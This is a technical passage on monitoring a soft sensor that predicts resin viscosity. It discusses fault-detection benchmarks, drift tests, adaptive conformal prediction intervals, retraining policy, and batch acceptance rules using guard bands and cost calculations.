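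Other papers combine both kinds of error in one score. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* reports an F1 score of 0.896 for its method, the best of those it compared. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Since 800 of the 960 samples in a standard test run are faulty, a detector that flagged every sample would score 0.91. The paper also reports that its method keeps false alarms low, but this cannot be determined from the F1 score.

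*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports a mean ROC-AUC of about 0.77. ROC-AUC is the probability that a faulty sample scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. The mean includes faults 3, 9 and 15, which most studies leave out because researchers consider them practically undetectable. If the ROC-AUC for each of those three were 0.5, leaving them out would raise the mean to 0.82. According to the paper, studies also differ in how they split the data, combine samples and define their measures.

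### Why simulated faults flatter the detectors

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman simulation and on real data from three pilot-scale distillation processes. The detectors' average AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, where 1 is perfect) was 0.906 on the simulation and 0.361 on the real data. The paper's *Supporting Information* lists the individual results. PCA's F1 score fell from 0.863 on the simulation to 0.545 on the real data. The detector with the best F1 score on the real data reached only 0.590, and it had ranked 28th of 30 on the simulation.

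Differences in the share of faulty samples and in labelling, rather than in difficulty, may explain part of the AUPRC gap. A detector with no skill has an AUPRC equal to the share of faulty samples, which can differ greatly between data sets. The simulated fault runs are also labelled faulty throughout, although the pressure curve in one of them changes only at around sample 170. But the ranking of the detectors changed as well, so success on the simulation is a poor basis for choosing one.

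The plotted examples suggest one reason. In the simulated fault, the pressure drops sharply, overshoots and then settles around a new mean, so every later sample is evidence of the fault. In the real example, the pressure falls for a limited period, varies more and then recovers. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) calls the simulated data "considerably better behaved than real process data", and *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) adds that simulation alone does not fully capture the variability and noise of a real process.

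Benchmark conclusions can also depend on a few of the methods tested. *Deep anomaly detection on Tennessee Eastman process data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) recommended methods based on reconstruction, such as autoencoders. In the 2026 comparison, these methods had the lowest average F1 score on the real data (0.482). But two of the eight scored below 0.3, and the other six averaged 0.549, about the same as PCA.

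Real process data are becoming easier to get. *NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection that includes labelled data from a running BASF process. But a resin maker learns more from its own records by checking whether a detector flags past periods that everyone agrees were unusual.

### Finding the reading responsible

To find the cause of a flag, an engineer can use a contribution plot. The SPE is a sum with one term for each sensor, and the plot shows each term as a bar, so the engineer starts with the tallest. In another simulated polyethylene reactor with fouling, MacGregor and Kourti found that the largest contributions came from the second zone's exit temperature and its coolant. Together, these suggest poor heat transfer and therefore fouling. They write that such plots narrow the search but do not identify the cause with certainty.

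The two-sensor example shows how a plot can mislead. Suppose the resin is fine but a broken thermometer reads 3 standard deviations too high, so the readings are +3 for temperature and 0 for pressure. The kept component implies +1.5 and −1.5, which leaves a residual of 1.5 for each sensor. Both bars therefore have the same height, although the pressure gauge is fine. The SPE is 4.5, the same as for the batch with +1.5 on both sensors. The bars don't show whether the thermometer is broken, the pressure gauge is broken or the material has changed.

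Engineers call this smearing. *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation* finds it in all three methods of calculating contributions that it examines. It is worse for sensors that were correlated in the training data, which are the ones for which multivariate monitoring is most useful. According to Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, ordinary contributions can point to the wrong sensor even when a single sensor has a large fault. They propose correcting one reading at a time and measuring how much the SPE or T² falls. With only two sensors, correcting either one removes the whole SPE, so the method needs more correlated readings to identify the faulty one.

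Controllers cause a different mistake in diagnosis. Ammar Khodja and colleagues show a contribution plot for fault 4, in which the reactor's cooling water arrives at the wrong temperature. The tallest bar is for the cooling water flow, because the controller changed the flow to compensate. A technician who took the plot literally would inspect a valve that was working properly. The monitored variables should still include controller outputs, because the controller may hold the reactor temperature so steady that the fault shows only at the valve.

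For batch C, the engineers should first check the thermometer and the pressure gauge, each against a second instrument. If both are accurate, the new raw material is the most likely cause.

### Choosing the limits

Even 99% limits can produce many false flags when checks are frequent. A system that checks one reading a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. With a T² chart and an SPE chart, each at 99%, up to 2% of normal readings exceed at least one limit, which gives up to about 29 false flags a day. With a single check per batch, the same limits would wrongly flag up to one normal batch in 50, which may be acceptable.

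To keep the combined false-flag rate at 1%, the engineers can give each chart half of it. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023) divides the rate between its charts in this way. On the resin line, this would raise the T² limit from 11.8 to about 13.4. At one reading a minute, reducing false flags to one a day would require a limit of about 99.965% on each chart. Setting such strict limits by ranking calibration readings requires at least 2,879 readings.

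These counts are long-run averages. Readings a minute apart are similar, so false flags tend to cluster, and a plant could have three quiet days followed by an hour of alarms. For the same reason, 2,879 consecutive calibration readings contain far less information than 2,879 independent ones. Requiring three high readings in a row before raising a flag removes isolated spikes but does little against clusters, and it delays a real warning by two minutes.

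Cumulative charts are another way to balance detection speed against false alarms. They add up deviations over time instead of testing each reading alone, and MacGregor and Kourti note that these charts detect small shifts sooner.

Raising a detection limit can only lower the false-positive and detection rates or leave them unchanged, so one limit cannot be best for both unless the detector separates faulty from normal samples perfectly. Ammar Khodja and colleagues nevertheless report that the mean plus three standard deviations gave the lowest false-positive rate and the highest detection rate for all five methods. They also equate this limit with 99.73% confidence, but that figure applies to normally distributed values with limits on both sides. Reconstruction errors have only an upper limit and are usually skewed.

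Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that pilot plants change their settings on purpose, so a fault detector must distinguish these changes from faults. A soft sensor, however, should flag both. If the resin maker deliberately runs a batch 20 degrees hotter than any in the training data, nothing is wrong with the plant, but the soft sensor still wasn't trained on such a batch.

### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

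The main objection to all these detectors is that they only measure whether the inputs are unusual, while operators need to know whether the prediction is wrong. Even perfect scores on the Tennessee Eastman benchmark would not show that a detector can identify wrong predictions, because the comparisons above test the detection of faults, not of soft sensor errors.

An input flagged as unusual can be harmless for one model and a problem for another. The invented batch with +4 for temperature and −4 for pressure follows the known relation between the two but lies outside the known range. If viscosity keeps changing with temperature as it did before, a linear model will predict it well. A random forest probably won't, because it cannot extrapolate.

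Engineers can make flags more relevant by choosing the components differently. Partial least squares, which MacGregor and Kourti also describe, finds combinations of readings that predict the quality value, rather than those that merely vary a lot. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) has a similar aim. A strange reading from a sensor that never affected viscosity then has little influence on T². But a new raw material could make a previously irrelevant reading important, so dropping the SPE chart for the remaining variation would be risky.

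The opposite case, a process change that doesn't affect any reading, is more dangerous. If a material thickens the resin in this way, neither T² nor an autoencoder can flag it, however well the engineers choose the limits. Training one detector on several products can also hide changes. A pressure that is normal for one grade may be a sign of trouble in another, but the detector may accept it in both. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies a blind spot of autoencoders in plants with several products and proposes detectors that take the product into account.

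Adding another input is often a better remedy than improving the detector. The resin maker knows from its purchasing records that batch C contains material from a new supplier. A rule that identifies any supplier, grade or recipe missing from the training data needs no statistics and would have flagged batch C even if all the correlations had held. Tests on incoming raw material would also help. At Merck, such tests largely separated the batches from before and after the supplier's move.

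Each plant has to measure how often a flag coincides with a large error. If the resin line's limits wrongly flag 2% of ordinary batches, 200 such batches produce about four flags, which is far too few to compare prediction errors with and without a flag. The engineers could send every flagged batch to the laboratory, along with a random sample of the others, and compare the errors after a year or two. Without the random sample, nobody would discover the unflagged batches that the model predicted badly.

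The laboratory may well find that batch C has a viscosity of 443 mPa·s. The flag would still have been right, because C differed from the training batches and the engineers had no evidence that a prediction for such material would be accurate.

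## Keeping the intervals valid when the process drifts

Drift breaks the exchangeability that the resin line's intervals rely on, because it makes the order of the batches matter. Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, list many causes of drift in factories. Four of them could affect the resin line as follows:

| Cause | Possible effect | Visible before the laboratory result? |
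|---|---|---|
| Tool wear | A worn mixer gives a different viscosity at the same readings | Only if another reading, such as motor current, also changes |
| New supplier | The material thickens the resin | In purchasing records, but not always in the readings |
| Sensor ageing | The thermometer gradually reads too high | Usually, because temperature no longer fits the other readings |
| Season | Humid air changes the raw material | Only if the plant measures humidity |

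A model that is well calibrated at first can lose its calibration as the process drifts. Jourdan and colleagues used 36 months of data from a gas-sensor rig and trained seven classifiers on half of the runs from the first ten months. On the other half, all seven gave well-calibrated confidence values. Over the next 26 months, all of them became much less accurate and their calibration deteriorated, though the random forest's deteriorated least.

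A deviation flag is based on a single batch. Drift detectors compare whole periods, so they can find changes too small to make any one batch look unusual.

### Tests on the inputs

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one sensor's recent readings with its training readings, so the plant can run it without waiting for laboratory results. For every possible value, it calculates the share of readings at or below that value in each set, and the test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. With 200 training batches and 50 recent ones, a difference above about 0.22 is significant at the 5% level. Even if a change moves every new reading outside the old range, the plant has to wait for about 11 batches after the change before the difference is that large.

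The population stability index divides the readings into bins and compares the share of recent readings in each bin, r, with the share of training readings, t:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (r_i-t_i)\ln\frac{r_i}{t_i}$$

A common rule of thumb is that an index above 0.25 indicates a major change, but with small samples the index can often exceed 0.25 by chance. With ten bins, 200 training batches and 50 recent ones, it averages about 0.22 even when nothing has changed, and roughly one check in three exceeds 0.25. Using three bins lowers the average to 0.05.

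Both tests check one sensor at a time, so they miss changes in the correlation between sensors. They also miss concept drift. In *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, Mougan and Nielsen (2022) point out that a shift in an irrelevant input can trigger such tests without making the predictions worse, which leads to unnecessary retraining. They propose monitoring the width of prediction intervals instead, and report that it follows the model's actual errors more closely. However, the width also depends only on the inputs, so it misses concept drift too.

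### Charts of the errors

Laboratory results show directly whether predictions have become worse. Suppose the resin line's errors (laboratory value minus prediction) are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 11 mPa·s. If a new material then raises every true viscosity by 11 mPa·s, coverage of the ±18 mPa·s intervals falls from 90% to about 73%.

A CUSUM chart adds up the errors, after subtracting a small allowance k from each one:

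$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

The allowance k keeps the sum near zero while the errors average zero. A usual choice for k is half a standard deviation, here 5.5, with an alarm when the sum exceeds five standard deviations, here 55. After the change, the sum grows by an average of 5.5 per result and raises the alarm after about ten results. An ordinary chart with three-sigma limits would take about 44. With a second sum for errors in the other direction, CUSUM raises a false alarm about once in 465 results, no more often than the ordinary chart.

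An EWMA chart plots a weighted average in which older errors count for less:

$$z_t=\lambda e_t+(1-\lambda)z_{t-1}$$

With λ at 0.1, it detects this change about as quickly as CUSUM. Both charts can miss errors that grow in both directions while still averaging zero, so engineers should also chart the absolute errors.

Rolling coverage is simpler to explain to an operator but slower to detect a change. The engineers count the misses among the last 50 results, where they expect five. If they set the alarm at 12 misses, about 0.3% of 50-result windows reach it by chance. After the change, the expected count rises to 12 only once about 42 new results have arrived, although chance may trigger the alarm earlier. The method is slow because it counts an error of 19 the same as an error of 60.

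All these delays are counted in laboratory results, not batches. If the plant tests every tenth batch, the ten results that CUSUM needs take 100 batches to collect.

### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale tests whether batches are exchangeable by betting that they are not. The system ranks each new batch's error among all errors so far and converts the rank into a conformal p-value. If the batches are exchangeable and the system breaks ties at random, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

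The bet starts with a capital of 1, and a simple rule multiplies the capital by 1/(2√p) after each batch, where p is the batch's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Under exchangeability the average multiplier is 1, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Three batches with p-values of 0.01 would bring it from 1 to 125. The 1% limit holds however long the plant keeps checking, whereas a chart that tests each batch at 1% has that chance of a false alarm at every batch.

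The method detects a change more slowly after a quiet period. Twenty ordinary batches typically reduce the capital to about 0.02, and it must then grow about 5,000-fold to reach 100. Engineers can restart the bet regularly, but the 1% false-alarm limit then applies to each restart separately. The method can also miss a change completely, because the system adds large new errors to the set it ranks later errors against, and errors of that size gradually stop looking unusual. A martingale based on input scores does not need to wait for laboratory results, but it cannot detect concept drift.

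### Adaptive conformal inference

Detectors raise an alarm but leave the intervals as they are. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the intervals after every result:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here α is the target miss rate, α with a subscript is the rate the system currently uses to calculate intervals, and γ is the step size. A miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0. With a target of 0.10 and a γ of 0.02, a miss lowers the current rate by 0.018 and a hit raises it by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss.

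Three misses in a row lower the rate from 0.10 to 0.082, 0.064 and then 0.046. The resin line's interval uses the error with rank 100 × (1 − 0.046), rounded up, so it moves from the 90th to the 96th smallest error. After six misses in a row, the rate is −0.008 and the formula gives a rank of 101. No calibration error has a rank that high, so the next nine batches get infinitely wide intervals, which count as hits.

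This behaviour is the reason for the method's long-run guarantee. The current rate cannot fall below −γ, because a negative rate gives an infinite interval and the next result is then certain to be a hit. It cannot rise above 1 + γ for the opposite reason. Since every miss and hit moves the rate by a known amount, a rate that stays within limits also limits the number of misses. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T results the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most:

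$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}=\frac{0.92}{0.02\,T}=\frac{46}{T}$$

After 200 results, this allowance is 23 percentage points, but most of it is for too few misses. The same proof limits the excess of misses to (0.10 + 0.02)/(0.02 T), or 6/T, which is 3 percentage points after 200 results.

The guarantee holds without any assumption about the process, but only on average over time. A plant could meet it with infinite intervals for most batches and very narrow ones for the rest. An acceptance test should therefore report how many intervals were infinite.

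A larger γ makes the intervals adapt faster but their widths less steady. In a stable process with γ at 0.02, the current rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, which halves this variation, but three misses would then move the resin interval only to the 92nd smallest error. In their tests on stock-market volatility, coverage over 500-day periods stayed within the range expected by chance, while intervals with a fixed rate failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage figure for each date included the 250 days after it, so a plant could not use this measure as a live alarm.

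Later versions address the choice of step size and the slow reaction. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts to changes in the size of the shift and bounds coverage over shorter periods. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the past errors that determine the interval width and keeps the same long-run guarantee.

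### Late laboratory results

The update rule assumes that each result arrives before the next prediction. If the resin line finishes a batch every hour and the laboratory takes four hours, a result can first affect the interval four batches later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a rule for this case, where τ is the delay:

$$\alpha_{t+\tau}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

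With a delay of four, the rule splits production into four interleaved sequences. Batches 1, 5 and 9 share one rate, batches 2, 6 and 10 share another, and so on. Three misses in a row fall into three different sequences and lower each rate only to 0.082, so the interval uses the 92nd smallest error instead of the 96th. Each sequence receives only a quarter of the results, so the limit on excess misses rises from 6/T to 24/T, or 12 percentage points after 200 results.

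*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) keeps a single rate and updates it whenever a result arrives. On the resin line, this would limit excess misses to about 8.6/T. Three misses would still lower the rate to 0.046, but only after all three results had arrived. The method discards results that arrive after a maximum delay, so a plant would lose information if its laboratory had a backlog.

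Whether a delay matters depends on how long disturbances last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time the pattern in the errors takes to fade. A delay of four batches is short if a single lot of raw material affects 40 batches, but if a disturbance lasts only three, the intervals widen after it has passed. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when each error resembled the previous one, but less well when the process switched between states or its noise level varied.

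### Selective laboratory results

A plant that tests only some batches learns nothing about its misses on the others. If it tests at random, it can compensate. The rule in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) updates the rate only when a result exists and divides the step by the probability p of obtaining one:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

If the resin maker tests one batch in ten, a γ of 0.02 becomes an effective step of 0.2. A single miss then lowers the rate from 0.10 to −0.08, and the intervals stay infinite until five tested batches have been hits, which takes about 50 batches. A γ of 0.002 would avoid this, but the intervals would adapt ten times more slowly. The long-run guarantee holds in both cases but is of little practical use with so few results.

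Tests chosen by judgement cause a worse problem, because coverage can look right across the observed results while being poor for some of the available actions. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose between actions and see only the result of the action they chose, as a plant does when it chooses between recipes. In one synthetic case, where the probability of choosing an action could be as low as 0.1%, nominal 90% intervals contained only about 42% of the results that the worst-covered action would have produced.

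Qiao and colleagues also correct for the probability that a result is observed. This greatly reduced the gap in their tests on synthetic data, but the gains varied on other data. The correction requires these probabilities to be known and above zero. If operators never test batches that look good, no formula can recover the missing results.

Selection also matters when every result eventually arrives. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows that intervals from adaptive methods can miss the true value too often on selected cases even when overall coverage is on target, and proposes updating the threshold using only those cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same remedy for ordinary conformal prediction. The resin maker could therefore track a separate miss rate for the batches it accepts, provided it sends a random sample of them to the laboratory.

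### Weighted calibration and sliding windows

Weighted calibration gives more influence to past batches that resemble current production. Suppose that 9 of the 99 calibration batches came from cold weather, but half of current production does. Each cold-weather batch should then count ten times as much as each of the other 90. The effective number of calibration batches is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

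$$\frac{(90\times1+9\times10)^2}{90\times1^2+9\times10^2}=\frac{180^2}{990}\approx33$$

The method needs no new laboratory results, so it can react before the first one arrives. But it assumes accurate weights and no concept drift.

A sliding window uses only the latest errors, so it can respond to concept drift once the laboratory has measured it, but it reacts more slowly than the adaptive rule. The resin line's largest calibration error is 31 mPa·s, and a window of 99 results must contain ten errors above 31 before its intervals become wider than ±31. If the plant tests one batch in ten, that window also spans 990 batches. Engineers can combine the two methods by taking the errors from the window and setting the rank with the adaptive rule, as Gibbs and Candès did.

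In *Enhancing Operational Safety with Conformal Prediction in Soft Sensors*, Diniz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) tested sliding windows at a Brazilian company's copper-processing plant. A soft sensor in the plant's programmable logic controller estimates the ore flow on a conveyor from its motor current, because the scale is too far downstream for good control. The team added 95% intervals to these estimates, using windows of 10 to 100 past errors. With a window of 100, the intervals covered 95.3% of the values and had an average width of 287 tonnes per hour. With a window of 40, they were narrower, at 244 tonnes per hour, but covered only 84.9%.

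Because readings one second apart resemble each other, 40 seconds of errors represent only a brief state of the plant. This is a more likely cause of the 84.9% coverage than the small window alone, since the usual rank rule gives about 95% coverage for 40 exchangeable errors as well as for 100. The right window length therefore depends on how long such states last.

The test is also less realistic than the setting suggests. It used data from a single day and simulated the controller on a laptop. The team aligned the scale readings with the motor readings, which removed the delay. As the paper defines the method, the window includes the error of the reading that the interval is supposed to cover, which would not yet be available in a running plant. The calculation took less than 0.1 seconds, but the team has not yet tested it on the controller itself.

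### Twelve methods under increasing shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, preprint, October 2026) gives the broadest comparison of how methods perform without adaptation. It covers 12 methods on seven public data sets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and turbofan engine life. The researchers tuned every method only on the original conditions and ran each test five times with 95% intervals.

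They tested three levels of shift. The first was an ordinary random split. In most of the soft-shift tests, the new cases were concentrated at one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlapped with the training data. For the hard shift, five data sets had new cases entirely outside the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training data. Of the other two, one had a new engine fault and the other had an air sensor's first winter. The table shows average coverage in per cent for eight of the methods, and their average interval width under hard shift as a percentage of the target's range.

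| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 70 | 56 |
| Deep ensemble | 96 | 91 | 60 | 41 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96 | 93 | 65 | 31 |
| Quantile forest | 93 | 92 | 55 | 26 |
| Split conformal | 96 | 89 | 48 | 22 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96 | 91 | 56 | 31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 75 | 67 |
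| Weighted conformalized quantile regression | 96 | 95 | 88* | 36* |

*Only where the method returned a finite interval.

Under soft shift, most methods' coverage in their worst subgroup was another 5 to 10 points below their average. Under hard shift, tree-based methods did worst where the new cases lay outside the training range, because they cannot extrapolate. Gaussian processes had better average coverage in large part because their intervals were very wide. The ensemble's intervals tended to widen where its errors were larger, but not by enough.

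The weighted method returned infinite intervals, which always contain the true value, for 85% of the hard-shift cases. On the concrete data, it gave finite intervals for only 3% of cases, and these contained the true value just 67% of the time. Exact weights did not reduce the number of infinite intervals under soft shift, so a shortage of relevant calibration cases caused them, not poor estimates of the weights.

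The benchmark grades shifts by severity rather than speed, and only the air-sensor data show coverage over time. Before December, the four methods covered 93% to 97% of measurements. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for the ensemble and 86% to 93% for conformalized quantile regression. Coverage dropped as soon as winter began and stayed lower. At most 1.6% of the new readings were outside the earlier range of any single input, so simple range checks would have missed most of the affected hours.

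Across methods and data sets, coverage tended to fall most where prediction errors grew most (rank correlation 0.74), which supports charting the errors. Lawal and colleagues did not test adaptive conformal inference, so their study does not show how many laboratory results it would need to restore coverage.

Even without a shift, split conformal coverage of new engines in their data fell from 96% to 90% when the calibration data came from engines that the model had already trained on. For the same reason, the resin maker should keep all batches from one lot of raw material together when it divides its data for recalibration.

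### When to retrain

Adaptive intervals can restore coverage, but they do not make the predictions more accurate. If the new material always adds 11 mPa·s to the viscosity, retraining can remove the resulting error, while adaptation only widens the interval around the prediction.

Scheduled retraining needs no detector and can follow a drift too slow to raise an alarm. It also makes it easier to plan the approval of each new model. But if the process changes suddenly just after retraining, a poor model stays in use until the next scheduled retraining. Triggered retraining responds sooner, but it is subject to false alarms, and the alarm usually comes before the plant has enough data to train and calibrate a new model. With ten results from the new material, for example, a finite 90% interval would need nine for calibration, leaving one for training.

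For the resin line, it would be sensible to retrain the model on a regular schedule to handle slow drift, and to use an alarm that suspends the model until enough new results exist. This suggestion is based on the delays above and has not been tested. The Merck team found that frequent retraining worked best, but it compared only fixed schedules.

Both approaches can hide a fault that somebody should repair. Suppose a worn pump raises the resin's viscosity by 1 mPa·s a week without affecting any sensor reading. A model that learns the new level every week keeps its errors small, so its error charts show no alarm and its coverage stays near 90%. After 30 weeks the viscosity is 30 mPa·s higher, and the pump is still wearing out. If the fault also changes sensor readings, retraining the deviation detector on recent batches makes it classify those readings as normal.

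The plant should therefore keep frozen copies of the original model and detector running alongside the updated ones, without using the frozen copies for decisions. In the pump example, the frozen model's error would reach 30 mPa·s, and its CUSUM chart would raise an alarm long before that. Engineers should also chart the interval width and the adaptive rate, and investigate if the rate stays well below 0.10. Before they approve retraining, they should look for a physical cause, since a new supplier may justify a new model but a worn pump should be repaired.

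## Deciding whether to accept, test or hold

The resin line turns each prediction into one of three actions by applying this rule in order:

1. If the batch has a deviation flag, hold it until an engineer has found the cause.
2. If there is no flag and the whole interval lies inside the specification, accept the batch.
3. If there is no flag but the interval crosses a specification limit, send the batch to the laboratory.

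The flag comes first because the interval for an unfamiliar batch may not be valid. The table shows the results for batches A, B and C and for a new batch, D, which has a predicted viscosity of 450 mPa·s. Only C is flagged.

| Batch | Prediction | 90% interval | Action at 90% | 99% interval | Action at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 445 | 427 to 463 | Accept | 414 to 476 | Accept |
| B | 468 | 450 to 486 | Test | 437 to 499 | Test |
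| C | 442 | 424 to 460 | Hold | 411 to 473 | Hold |
| D | 450 | 432 to 468 | Accept | 419 to 481 | Test |

If the plant holds batch C, a laboratory test would show whether that batch is good, but the plant would also have to decide what to do with the next batch from the same supplier.

Only batch D's treatment depends on the level of the interval, so the plant needs a reason for choosing one level over the other.

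### Deriving the level from costs

Suppose a laboratory test costs 200 euros, including the delay, and a bad batch that reaches a customer costs 20,000. If p is the chance that a batch is out of specification, accepting it untested costs 20,000 × p on average, so testing is cheaper when p is above 1%. The calculation assumes that the laboratory detects every bad batch and that 20,000 euros is the extra cost of finding the fault at the customer's site instead of in the plant.

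A 90% interval is too narrow for a 1% threshold. If its upper end is at the specification limit and half of the values outside the interval lie above it, the chance of an escape is about 5%. Accepting such a batch costs 1,000 euros on average, five times the price of a test. If an escape cost only 2,000 euros, the threshold would be 10% and the 90% interval would be adequate.

At 99% the half-width is 31 mPa·s. Batch A still passes with 4 mPa·s to spare, but batch D's interval exceeds the upper limit by 1 mPa·s. The largest calibration error sets this half-width, and D would have passed if that error had been 30 mPa·s. The engineers should therefore first check the laboratory record for the batch that produced the error. D is discussed again under human review, once its laboratory result is known.

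### Errors among the accepted batches

The 99% intervals, like the 90% intervals, can have lower coverage among accepted batches than overall. In 1,000 batches, they miss at most ten laboratory results on average. If the plant accepts 700 batches and all ten misses are among them, the error rate for accepted batches is 10/700, or about 1.4%. Lowering the overall miss rate to 0.7% would offset this, but that requires at least 142 calibration batches, and the plant would accept even fewer batches because the intervals would be wider.

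The engineers could also calibrate only on past batches that a fixed rule would have accepted. *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control* (2023) develops such a method and reports narrower intervals than an older correction that widens every interval. A 99% interval would need 99 accepted calibration batches, so at an acceptance rate of 70% the resin line would again need about 142 in total. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) shows that correct coverage for any one selected case does not always limit the expected share of misses among all selected cases. A supply contract should therefore state which of these two guarantees the plant is making.

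Conformal selection does without intervals and limits the expected share of bad items among those accepted. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, introduced it for outcomes that must exceed a single limit. Hao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection*, extended it to outcomes that must lie between two limits, as the resin's viscosity must. Without their random tie-breaking, the procedure for the resin line is:

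1. For each waiting batch, calculate the margin between its prediction and the nearer specification limit.
2. Count the calibration batches that had at least this margin but turned out to be out of specification. Add one and divide by the number of calibration batches plus one. This is the batch's p-value.
3. Sort the p-values of the m waiting batches from smallest to largest. Find the highest rank l at which the p-value is no larger than q × l/m, and accept every batch up to that rank.

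q is the permitted share of bad batches among those accepted. Step 3 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which corrects for testing many batches at once. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) notes that using conformal p-values without this correction would give too many errors, but that the correction can leave many good items unselected.

Hao and colleagues show that running a separate selection for each limit and accepting the batches that pass both does not guarantee q. One of their simulations set the permitted share q at 30%, far higher than a plant would. The simpler methods gave shares that were too high (37.7%) or too low (20.1%), while the new method reached 28.7%.

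Suppose none of the resin line's 99 calibration batches was out of specification. Every waiting batch then has a p-value of 1/100, so with q at 1% the procedure accepts all of them, including B. This is consistent with the guarantee, because if less than 1% of production is bad, accepting everything keeps the share of bad batches below 1%. But the cost calculation applies to each batch separately, so a low average across hundreds of safe batches doesn't justify shipping B untested.

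A limit on the average therefore suits a promise to the customer, but a decision on a single batch requires that batch's own risk. For the average, *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds that hold for every acceptance threshold at once, so a plant can compare several thresholds before choosing one.

### Guard bands

Measuring instruments have errors too, and metrologists have standard rules for deciding whether a measured item meets its specification. The main guide, JCGM 106, *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), defines a guard band as the interval between a specification limit and an acceptance limit. The acceptance limits lie inside the specification to protect the customer. The resin line's 99% rule creates a guard band of 31 mPa·s at each end, so the plant accepts only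 predictions from 431 to 449 mPa·s.

Without guard bands, an item measured right at the limit can have a 50% chance of being bad. Even a value well inside the specification may be weak evidence that an item conforms if the instrument is imprecise. OIML gives the example of a motor oil whose viscosity must be between 12.5 and 16.3 mm²/s. The measured value is 13.6 with a standard uncertainty of 1.8, so the oil has only a 66% chance of conforming.

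The guide also separates two kinds of risk. The specific consumer's risk is the chance that a particular accepted item is bad. The global consumer's risk is the chance that the next item will be bad and accepted, so it also depends on how often the process produces bad items. In a calculated example, a machine makes resistors of which 10% are out of specification. With a narrow guard band, the inspection accepts 84 of 100 resistors, about one of which is bad, and rejects 16, seven of which are good. The resin line avoids some of these false rejections by testing doubtful batches instead of rejecting them.

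ISO 14253-1 sets default rules for deciding whether measured workpieces and measuring equipment meet their specifications. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023) adopts the 2017 edition unchanged, and ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017) lists that edition as confirmed in 2023. Unless the parties agree otherwise in writing, the supplier must show a conformance probability of at least 95%. For normally distributed errors that are small compared with the specification, this requires a guard band of 1.65 standard uncertainties.

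Earlier editions used a factor of 2, which comes from a two-sided 95% interval. Near the upper limit, only errors in one direction can make a bad item look acceptable, so a factor of 2 rejected more items than necessary. The resin line's interval rule is too strict for the same reason. If its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 11 mPa·s, as in the earlier drift example, limiting the risk to 1% requires a guard band of 2.33 × 11, or 25.6 mPa·s, instead of 31. Batch D, which is 30 mPa·s below the limit, would then have a 0.3% chance of being out of specification, and the plant could accept it.

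The next table compares the rules over 1,000 unflagged batches. It assumes these normal errors and normally distributed predictions with a mean of 440 and a standard deviation of 8.7, so that the 99% rule accepts 70% of the batches.

| Rule | Accepted predictions | Tests | Expected escapes | Expected cost (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | All | 0 | 4.34 | 87,000 |
| 90% interval | 418 to 462 | 11 | 3.32 | 69,000 |
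| 1% risk from the normal curve | 425.6 to 454.4 | 98 | 1.55 | 51,000 |
| 99% interval | 431 to 449 | 301 | 0.55 | 71,000 |
| Test everything | None | 1,000 | 0 | 200,000 |

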